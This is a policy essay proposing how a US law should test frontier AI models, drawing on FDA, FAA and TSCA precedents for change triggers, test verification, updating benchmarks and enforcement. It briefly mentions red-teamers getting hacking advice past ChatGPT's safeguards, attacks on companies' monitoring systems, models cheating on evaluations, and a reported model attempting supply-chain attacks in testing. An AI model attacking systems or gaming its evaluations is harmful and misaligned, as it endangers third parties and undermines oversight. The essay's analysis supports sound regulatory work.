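| Ten updates each raise a hacking score by 5% | Missed, if the list exempts small updates | Caught, if testers compare with the last fully tested version | Caught late |
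| Outsiders find a new way past the safeguards | Missed | Missed | Caught late |
| The developer tightens a filter | Tested needlessly, unless the list exempts it | Not tested | Not tested until the next date |

A list of changes is the easiest trigger for developers to follow, because they know what they have changed before release. But vague terms can make a list hard to apply consistently. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had not clearly defined "substantial" or "affect", and that its officials disagreed about how to apply the rule. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model without defining the phrase. A numerical limit is clearer but can miss dangerous changes. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider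 only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on Qi's ten examples used almost no compute, so it would fall far below that limit.

For a capability trigger, the choice of baseline is crucial. Suppose a gain of 10% requires a full review, and each update raises the score by 5%. If testers compare each update only with the one before, none ever qualifies, yet after ten updates the score has risen by

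1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%.

Measured against the last fully tested version, the second update already exceeds the limit. This trigger also misses changes that make a model behave worse without making it more capable, as happened with GPT-4o.

Retesting at fixed intervals is the only one of the three rules that reliably catches dangers in an unchanged product, such as a newly discovered way past its safeguards, but it is too slow to be the main rule. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, it would grow about 2.4-fold between tests six months apart.

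Regulators should therefore rely mainly on the list, with changes graded as they are for drugs. A developer would need approval before releasing a model from a new training run, publishing weights or removing a major safeguard. It would give 30 days' notice of substantial further training, or of tools that let the model act in new ways, unless an approved plan already covered the change. It could strengthen a safeguard at once and report the change afterwards, because a delay would leave users exposed to a known weakness.

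Every notice should include results from a short set of tests on the whole product, compared with results for the last version that had a full review. A large gain in a dangerous ability, or clearly worse behaviour, would require a new full review even if the developer considered the change minor. Developers would also need to retest models still in use every six months with the latest methods of attack. If a model's weights were already public, the results could only be used to warn people.

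## Deciding who runs the tests and who checks them

In all three US regimes, the company that wants to sell the product pays for the tests and usually runs them. Drug companies hire the doctors and contract firms that conduct their trials, Boeing flies its own test aircraft, and chemical manufacturers commission their own toxicity studies. The company knows the product best, but it also stands to profit from a favorable result, so the value of its tests depends on how well someone else checks them. In 1937, Massengill's own laboratory cleared Elixir Sulfanilamide. According to *Certified Safe*, an American Medical Association laboratory was the first to test the product for toxicity, and by then patients were dying.

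### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Northbrook, Illinois, ran more than a third of the toxicology tests in the United States. Makers of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals hired IBT and sent its reports to federal regulators. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, grew suspicious of an IBT rat study of the arthritis drug naproxen and examined the underlying records. Investigators learned that a faulty watering system had soaked one animal room, which staff called "the swamp". Many rats died there, and technicians replaced some with new animals without recording it. Auditors later rejected 618 of the 867 IBT studies they examined, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

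The FDA responded with good laboratory practice rules, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must write a protocol before a safety study begins, put one scientist in charge, identify each animal, and keep the raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, must inspect the work. FDA inspectors can compare the final report with the records, and the agency can disqualify a laboratory for serious violations. The EPA adopted similar rules for TSCA tests in 1983. A laboratory can follow all of these rules and still run a useless study, but its records should let an inspector find out what happened to each animal.

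Similar rules for AI would require developers to keep a transcript of every test run, along with the model's hash, its instructions, its tools and its computing budget. A regulator could also repeat the tests, which is rarely practical with a two-year rat study. Suppose a developer submits 200 results, ten of them false, and the regulator repeats 20 chosen at random. Each false result has a 90% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of picking at least one is roughly

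1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Repeating a test would expose an invented score more reliably than a slightly inflated one, because a model's answers vary from run to run and that variation could explain a small difference. It would not reveal flaws in the test itself.

### Registration, raw data and site visits

A company can also mislead without inventing anything, by publishing only its favourable trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's records of 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared as positive, and only three appeared as negative or questionable. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51.

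Since 2007, federal law has required sponsors to register most trials after Phase 1 on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must generally post results within a year of finishing the main measurements. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

FDA reviewers receive data on individual patients, so they can redo the company's analysis rather than rely on published results. For example, they can recount deaths or treat dropouts differently. Inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with medical records. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over several years, but the agency tries to choose the sites that matter most. In 2002 inspectors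 visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, the most of any site. She had fabricated data and later went to prison. When outside advisers met to consider the drug in January 2003, the FDA did not tell them about the problem because its investigation was still open.

Selective reporting would be easier in AI than in medicine because tests are much cheaper. A developer could run a hundred versions of an evaluation and submit only the most reassuring result. An AI law could require developers to register each formal evaluation before starting it and submit every result, including those from abandoned runs. The regulator would also need the transcripts, since cheating by the model may not show up in a summary score.

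### Why the FAA delegates to manufacturers' staff

Aircraft law goes further and lets some of a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator. The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in a 2005 rule. Under ODA, it authorises a company to run a unit of engineers and inspectors who can find that a design meets the FAA's requirements but who remain on the company's payroll.

The FAA delegates certification work because it has too few specialists. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that people outside the agency did more than 90% of this work. In 2019, Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell told senators that doing it all in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's unit for delegated work had about 1,500 members at the time, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. On the 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated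 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing and eventually 79 of 91.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of unit members, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An employee who finds a fault may delay a delivery that a manager has promised to a customer, and that manager may influence the employee's pay.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve new members of the large manufacturers' units and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with a member's work face civil penalties. The FAA can't delegate findings about certain critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight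 controls without a pilot's command.

These changes have not eliminated the pressure. In 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one case, the agency said, a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that it could be delivered on schedule, even though the member had found that the plane did not comply.

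Like the FAA, a frontier AI regulator would be tempted to delegate because much of the expertise is inside the companies. If it did, developers' testing staff would need the 2020 protections from the start. The regulator should also make its own findings about new kinds of dangerous ability, where a wrong assumption is most likely and the developer has the most to lose.

### What drug companies' fees bought

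In the early 1990s, the FDA typically took about two years to approve a new drug and could not afford enough reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies for applications. In return, the agency agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of those for especially promising drugs within six. If the FDA misses a target, the drug still needs its approval before it can be sold. But the fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates new targets with the industry.

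The bargain made reviews faster. The FDA hired hundreds of additional staff, and the Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined whether this speed led to safety problems. They found that approvals had become concentrated in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

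Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate, an odds ratio of 5.5, was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If companies had withdrawn 2% of the other drugs, that ratio would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved near the deadline, but the interval would run from under 3% to about 36%.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that correcting them left no statistically significant link. The original authors defended their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The greater risk of difficult drugs, which take longer to review, would not fully explain this pattern, because drugs approved just before a deadline also did worse than those approved after it. There is good evidence that deadlines changed when officials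 approved drugs, but weaker evidence that they made the decisions worse.

The bargain tied the money to the deadlines, but an AI law could separate them. It could charge every covered developer an annual fee, regardless of test results, and let Congress set the review targets without negotiating them with the companies. It could also allow the regulator one short extension, if the regulator published its reasons, so that it would not have to rush a decision when a review was unfinished. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic release.

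### CAISI's staff, access and influence

By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center has wide access to models but very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 specialists and no computing.

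The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often give it models that have reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

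CAISI's influence is much weaker than its access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Access within government has also been uneven. The think tank IFP notes that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release.

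The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. ABC News reports that supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry.

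Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a June order to stop publishing reports on leading models. The centre still published findings that summer on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If it publishes assessments of foreign models but not American ones, the public learns least about the models that an American testing law would mainly cover.

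### The British institute

AISI is better funded and has published much more. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Its 2026 publications include tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, and it has also attacked AI companies' internal monitoring systems.

The British government's AI testing lab shows how fast a well-staffed government tester can be. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff also needed only about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT despite the safeguards.

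Accounts differ on how much the institute can see beyond the finished model. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how leading models are trained, whereas the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but withhold training details. Either way, companies grant access voluntarily. The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't demand a model or training records as the FDA can demand patient data.

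Hiring is difficult even for AISI. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. Khan expects scarce specialists and classified facilities to cost a US evaluator more than computing, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. But AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Computing could take up more of the budget as models work for longer on each task.

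A budget the size of AISI's would not be excessive for an AI regulator. If five developers each released a model every 75 days, as Anthropic did in 2026, the regulator would review about 24 models a year. With $80 million, eight times CAISI's budget, it could spend about $3.3 million on each model, which is less than the FDA charges for one drug application.

### The independence of private evaluators

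Private evaluators have much of the relevant skill, but they usually work on the developer's terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies themselves or by vendors they choose. This overlooks government tests, but it fits most of the outside testing described in developers' system cards. IBT's customers also chose their laboratory, and favorable results were more useful to them than unfavorable ones.

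A financially independent evaluator may still lack enough access or the freedom to publish, as METR's short time with GPT-5 and Anthropic's redactions to its 2026 assessment showed. A statute could give accredited evaluators a right to see the developer's evidence under confidentiality rules and let the regulator settle disputes about redactions.

Whoever writes the tests can have a conflict of interest as well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Its maker, Scale, has sold training data to AI developers, and in 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in the company. DualChem may be an excellent test, but a regulator would need other experts to examine it before using it to judge Meta or its competitors.

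People move between these organisations too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies design and disclose their safety practices and the government verifies them. By the time it appeared, two contributors had joined Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the best testers, so rules on shareholdings, recusal and later employment are more practical. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute.

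The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure facilities. They would still depend on the government, so they would protect better against commercial pressure than against political pressure.

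### Dividing the work

Each kind of tester has a different weakness.

| | Government testers | Licensed private testers | Developers' own testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on weapons and intelligence, but limited by public pay | Strong in specialist areas, but few firms | Best knowledge of the model |
| Independence | No need for developers' money, but open to political pressure | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Weakest |
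| Secrecy | Can use classified information, but may hide results | Depend on clearances and developers' disclosures | See everything, but choose what to reveal |
| Speed | Days or weeks with enough staff | Can add capacity, but licensing takes time to set up | Fastest, and can test during training |

Khan questions whether a licensed private industry is necessary. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government tester might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testers could make sense if the number of model versions grows. The current 24 major releases a year, plus updates, could already be too many for a body the size of CAISI.

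Secrecy is a harder problem for government testers. Publishing the details of a biological test could help someone build a weapon, or help a developer train its model to pass. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The administration has not published the wider testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement to settle a records lawsuit. If nobody outside the government can examine a test, an error like the one in the 787's battery plan could go unnoticed for years.

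A sensible division would have developers run most of the tests, because they can start during training and know how to get the best performance from their models. Government staff would repeat a random sample of those tests and run the classified cyber and weapons tests. The regulator would assign private teams to attack the safeguards and pay them from the developers' annual fees. Cleared experts from outside the testing agency would review the classified tests. The regulator would publish at least a summary of every result, including those for American models.

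## Keeping the test rules up to date

A testing law may stay in force for decades, but a particular AI test may be useful for only a few months. The drafter therefore has to decide which document to put each test in, since that largely determines who can change the test and how fast.

US regulators use four layers of rules. Congress writes the statute. An agency writes binding regulations under that statute, usually after public comment. Guidance documents and private standards describe acceptable ways to comply. The narrowest layer is a condition an agency sets for one product, such as a special condition for an aircraft design.

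| Layer | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Overhaul of the Toxic Substances Control Act | 40 years after the original act |
| Regulation | Rewriting of the FAA's rules for small aeroplanes | Nine years from the first study to the new rules taking effect |
| Guidance | FDA advice on using fewer animals to test antibody drugs | Eight months from announcing the plan to publishing a draft |
| Condition for one product | Battery rules for the Boeing 787 | Three years before certification, but about three months after the 2013 battery failures |

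The 40 years include long periods when Congress wasn't seriously trying to change the law, whereas the other figures are measured from the start of work. Congress can also act quickly after a disaster, as it did when it passed the long-stalled 1938 drug act about eight months after the first Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The 787 shows that even a rule for one product can be slow when nothing forces the agency to hurry.

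### The FAA's small-aeroplane rules

Part 23 of the FAA's regulations covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. The old version sorted them largely by weight and engine type, because light aeroplanes had usually been simple. When manufacturers began building high-performance light aeroplanes, the FAA added stricter requirements, often based on those for airliners, and some of these also applied to simple aeroplanes (FAA, *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes*, 2016).

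The old rules also prescribed equipment. One section required an airspeed indicator, an altimeter and a magnetic compass. The new version instead requires the installed systems to give the pilot the information needed in each phase of flight. A single digital display can do this.

An advisory committee told the FAA that manufacturers avoided new designs because they could require special conditions or exemptions, which added delay and cost. The detailed rules also made it harder to fit better safety equipment to aeroplanes already in service.

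The FAA began studying the problem in 2008 and appointed the committee in 2011. In November 2013 Congress ordered a rewrite by December 2015, but the FAA finished a year late. The new rules took effect eight months after that, in August 2017, to give FAA and industry engineers time to learn the new system. Most commenters strongly supported the proposal, so the nine years were not the result of a long political fight.

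Part 23 now sets binding safety objectives, and ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes detailed methods for meeting them. The FAA decides which methods to accept, and a manufacturer can still propose its own. In May 2024, an FAA notice accepted methods based on the 2023 edition of one ASTM standard. The details therefore went from publication to acceptance in at most 17 months, without any change to the objectives.

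An AI law could use the same structure, but the regulator should give each accepted test an expiry date. The FAA still lets manufacturers comply by following the old detailed requirements, which is reasonable because a wing that was strong enough in 2016 is still strong enough. An AI test, however, can stop being informative as models improve.

### Animal tests in drug law

Until December 2022, the drug statute referred to "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" as evidence for starting human trials. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0 replaced that phrase with "nonclinical tests". The old phrase came from the 1962 amendments, although Cruelty Free International's *Non-animal tests are allowed* describes the requirement as 84 years old, counting from the 1938 drug act.

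Supporters of the change point out that animal tests are poor predictors. The FDA notes that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal studies are never approved, often because human trials reveal problems with safety or effectiveness. That figure doesn't show that the alternatives are better, and it doesn't count the dangerous drugs that animal tests kept out of human trials.

Changing the statute did not immediately change the regulations and guidance under it. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace animal tests for some monoclonal antibodies, a class of protein drugs. In December it issued draft guidance on reducing or skipping such tests, according to Hogan Lovells' *Congress, FDA advance policies to phase out animal testing*. In March 2026 the FDA issued a draft on how companies could show that an alternative method was valid.

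On 21 September 2026, 45 months after Congress changed the statute, the FDA (2026) replaced terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. It used a direct final rule, a quick procedure for changes that the agency expects nobody to oppose. By then both houses of Congress had passed bills ordering the FDA to update its regulations, but Species Unite's *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0* notes that the two houses still had to agree on one version.

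The statute and the regulations were inconsistent for almost four years. The new wording leaves the standard of evidence unchanged, so a company that wants to use human cells or a computer model instead of animals must still persuade the FDA that the results justify giving the drug to people. Congress could remove an old test from the law by changing a few words, but scientists still have to develop and validate a replacement.

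### How quickly AI tests become obsolete

AISI's cyber ranges include a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that networks without defences would soon be so easy to attack that they could not be used to distinguish between the strongest models.

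AISI had already started to need harder tests. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the detailed results.

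| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer". The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into a company whose security staff were fighting back. The two Astra models can no longer be told apart by success rate, but they still differ in time and cost, so a regulator could keep a test useful for longer by measuring those as well.

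ExploitBench is a similar case to Zero Energy. In July the British and American government testers used this public test to help assess the Chinese model Kimi K3. By September GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Models can still improve on some other tests. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still none of the "Elite" ones.

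AISI's 4.7-month doubling time gives a rough idea of what a delay costs. Over t months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 4.7).

If AI cyber capability kept growing at its recent rate, it would roughly triple in the eight months the FDA took to draft its antibody guidance, and grow about 760-fold in the 45 months it took to update its regulations on animal tests. Nobody can rely on the trend lasting that long, but a regulation that took close to four years to revise would be of little use for setting cyber scores.

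The regulator should replace safeguard tests most often, because an outdated one can pass vulnerable models. Developers could train their models to resist an old set of attacks while leaving them vulnerable to newer ones. An outdated capability test is less dangerous. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model that could complete The Last Ones. As models improved, the rule would cover more of them, including some that no longer added much to what attackers could already do. That would be wasteful, but it would err on the side of caution.

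It would also have to start building the next test before models beat the current one. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a developer could release two new models in the five months it takes to build another test like Zero Energy.

### Older drugs and chemicals under new standards

When regulators add a new test, they also have to decide what to do about products that went on sale without passing it. After Congress began requiring evidence of effectiveness in 1962, the FDA had to judge more than 3,400 drugs that it had cleared only for safety since 1938. It asked the National Academy of Sciences for help, and the academy began its review in April 1966, according to the academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study*.

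The FDA used the academy's findings to decide whether each drug worked for the uses on its label. If there was too little evidence, the company could ask for a hearing before the agency withdrew the drug's approval. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,200 products effective and about 1,050 ineffective, so nearly a third of those it had judged failed the new standard.

The remaining cases have taken much longer. In 1972 a federal court ordered the FDA to finish within four years. But the agency made its most recent final decision in May 2026, on pills combining oestrogen and male hormones, and a few proceedings are still open, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Drugs in those proceedings can stay on the market, so a company that expects to lose has good reason to prolong its case.

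The review also covered drugs "identical, related or similar" to the ones the academy had examined. Manufacturers had sold many of these copies without separate FDA approval. A finding against one drug could therefore affect a much larger group of products without a new study of each.

TSCA treated older products much more leniently. Companies could keep making the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use, and the EPA had no general duty or timetable for reviewing them. *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026) adds that people mistook this exemption for approval, and that industries built factories and supply chains around chemicals nobody had reviewed. Restricting any of these chemicals became more expensive the longer this continued.

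The law also made restrictions hard to defend. The EPA spent ten years preparing a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, and a court struck down most of the rule in 1991. By 2009, the agency had issued regulations to control only five existing chemicals, according to GAO. A single rule requiring tests could also take two to ten years.

The 2016 amendments changed the review of new chemicals and set deadlines for reviewing existing ones, starting with a group of ten. The EPA must now keep at least 20 high-priority chemicals under review. If it reviews 20 at a time and each review takes three years, it will finish about seven a year, and a thousand chemicals would take 150 years. Restrictions take more time after a review. In mid-2026 a new asbestos rule was still before a court, and the EPA had not yet proposed legally required restrictions on fourteen chemicals,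 according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

### Models already released

An AI regulator would face a much smaller backlog. Five developers working at Anthropic's pace would release about 36 models in eighteen months, and companies retire many older models. The regulator could test the most capable models first and, with enough staff, finish within about a year.

The statute should set a date by which each developer must submit test results for models it still offers. A developer that missed the date would have to stop offering the model until it complied. The FDA gave companies a reason to delay by leaving disputed drugs on sale, and this rule would avoid that. If many businesses relied on a model, the regulator could allow a short transition with tighter safeguards.

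That remedy wouldn't work for models with public weights, but testing them could still show hospitals, software companies and other potential targets what attackers can already do. It would also help officials judge how much they gain by restricting a newer model. In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in 2025, when they trailed by six to ten months. It cautioned that this finding did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the more recent jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

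The drug review offers a way to handle modified copies of AI models. A finding that a public model was dangerous could apply to every close derivative, unless the company offering one showed that its version was different. The regulator would then not have to test thousands of similar models separately.

### What flexible rules cost

Writing AI tests into guidance or standards would let the regulator replace them within months, but guidance has little legal force of its own. If a developer ignored it and the regulator refused the developer's model, a court might ask which legal requirement the developer had broken. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. An AI statute should therefore state expressly that the regulator may choose the tests and set the passing scores.

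Part 23 sets binding objectives but allows manufacturers some choice in how to meet them. A manufacturer that rejects the accepted standard must propose another method that satisfies the FAA. Similarly, an AI developer could be allowed to skip a listed biology test only if it showed that other evidence was at least as good.

Rules that are easy to tighten are also easy to loosen. An AI regulator under political pressure could raise the score that models are allowed to reach on a hacking test as easily as the FDA's leaders announced that they would require one trial by default. Drug law makes label warnings easier to strengthen than to weaken, and a drafter could do the same for AI tests. The regulator could introduce a stricter test immediately, but would have to publish its reasons and take comments before relaxing one.

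Private standards give companies more influence. Of the 692 comments on the Part 23 proposal, only about 30 came from individuals and the rest from industry and foreign authorities. Manufacturers have the expertise and can pay staff to spend months on a standards committee. They also have a strong reason to want safe aeroplanes, because crashes drive customers away. Much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people who had never bought it, so developers' interests are a weaker safeguard. If developers help draft AI standards, independent experts should have enough votes to block a weak standard, and the regulator should have to approve the result.

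California's SB 53 gives companies even more freedom by letting each one design its own safety practices and disclose them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The disclosures could help a regulator decide which practices to require, but until it does, a developer with weak practices can comply by describing them accurately.

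Classified tests are the easiest to change without public debate, but secrecy makes it harder to notice when a test has stopped working. ExploitBench scores are public, so outsiders know that it no longer separates the strongest models. If the same happened to the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, they might never find out. The government could publish the date of each revision and the share of recent models that reached the maximum score without revealing the questions.

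### What a statute can safely fix

Congress can safely write into law the parts of a testing duty that don't depend on the current state of AI. These include the harms developers must test for, their duty to produce the evidence, any minimum number of independent evaluations, the regulator's access to models, and what happens if a deadline passes without a decision.

A statute should describe the quality of evidence required rather than name a benchmark, a passing score or a particular method. The drug law's 1962 requirement for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" has lasted through more than sixty years of changes in medicine because it does this. The law also named a particular method, animal tests, and Congress eventually had to remove that reference.

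Congress can also set the procedure for keeping tests current in the statute. For example, every test could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons. If several models reached the maximum score sooner, the regulator would have to replace the test or add a harder one within a set number of days. In the meantime, a model with the maximum score on a test of dangerous ability would count as having that ability, so a developer could not escape the duty just because the regulator had no harder test.

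Leaving the details out of the statute also gives Congress fewer reasons to reopen it. When lawmakers amend a law to fix one outdated provision, they can weaken others. In August 2026, ten years after Congress strengthened TSCA, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

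## Enforcing the duty before and after release

Up-to-date tests achieve little if a developer can afford to ignore them, and a fine may not deter a large company. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion for offences that included promoting drugs for unapproved uses and failing to report safety data. The settlement was the largest for health fraud in American history at the time, but the three main drugs involved had brought in about $28 billion in sales over the period it covered. Refusing approval is a stronger sanction because the company then cannot sell the product at all.

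In aviation, too, Boeing's criminal fine over the 737 MAX was much smaller than the estimated cost of the aircraft's grounding. *Certified Safe* notes that Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion in 2021 over its conduct in certifying the aircraft, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. Boeing had estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

### Who else enforces a refusal

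A regulator's refusal to approve a drug works partly because other people act on it. Insurers rarely pay for unapproved drugs. Pharmacists buy from licensed wholesalers and can lose their licences for selling illegal drugs. Doctors who prescribe unapproved drugs risk lawsuits and professional discipline, and Carpenter and Ezell think the courts matter as much as the profession does. The system still has gaps, since people take dietary supplements for supposed health benefits or grow their own cannabis as medicine.

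Airlines have even more reason to comply, because they break the law each time they fly an aircraft that doesn't meet the FAA's requirements. In 2010 the FAA proposed fining American Airlines $24.2 million for 14,278 flights by aircraft whose wiring did not comply with an FAA order. The proposed fine was only about $1,700 a flight, but the airline had also cancelled some 3,000 flights in 2008 to inspect and fix the wiring. Airliners are also hard to hide, because they need runways and air traffic control, and FAA inspectors can examine them at airports.

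Chemicals have no equivalent of the pharmacist or the control tower, and a factory can use a new substance without selling it to anyone. TSCA partly makes up for this by forbidding businesses to use a chemical if they know, or have reason to know, that it was made without the required notice.

An AI law could borrow that rule by making it illegal for cloud companies, app stores and business customers to knowingly offer or use a model that the regulator had refused. Most large customers would probably comply, since their lawyers and insurers would insist on it. The rule would have much less effect on someone running downloaded weights at home.

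### Powers over products already on sale

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but it normally has to offer the company a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it presents an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Companies usually withdraw dangerous drugs themselves. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which more than 20 million Americans had taken, in September 2004 after a trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

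An earlier trial had suggested the danger in 2000, but Merck and the FDA did not agree on new label wording until April 2002. The FDA could not order the change. Congress gave it that power in 2007, along with the power to require new safety studies after approval.

The FAA can act much faster. If it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying them. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft, and on 24 January it approved an inspection procedure for returning them to service. The directive named the aircraft and the part, so airlines could keep flying other 737s.

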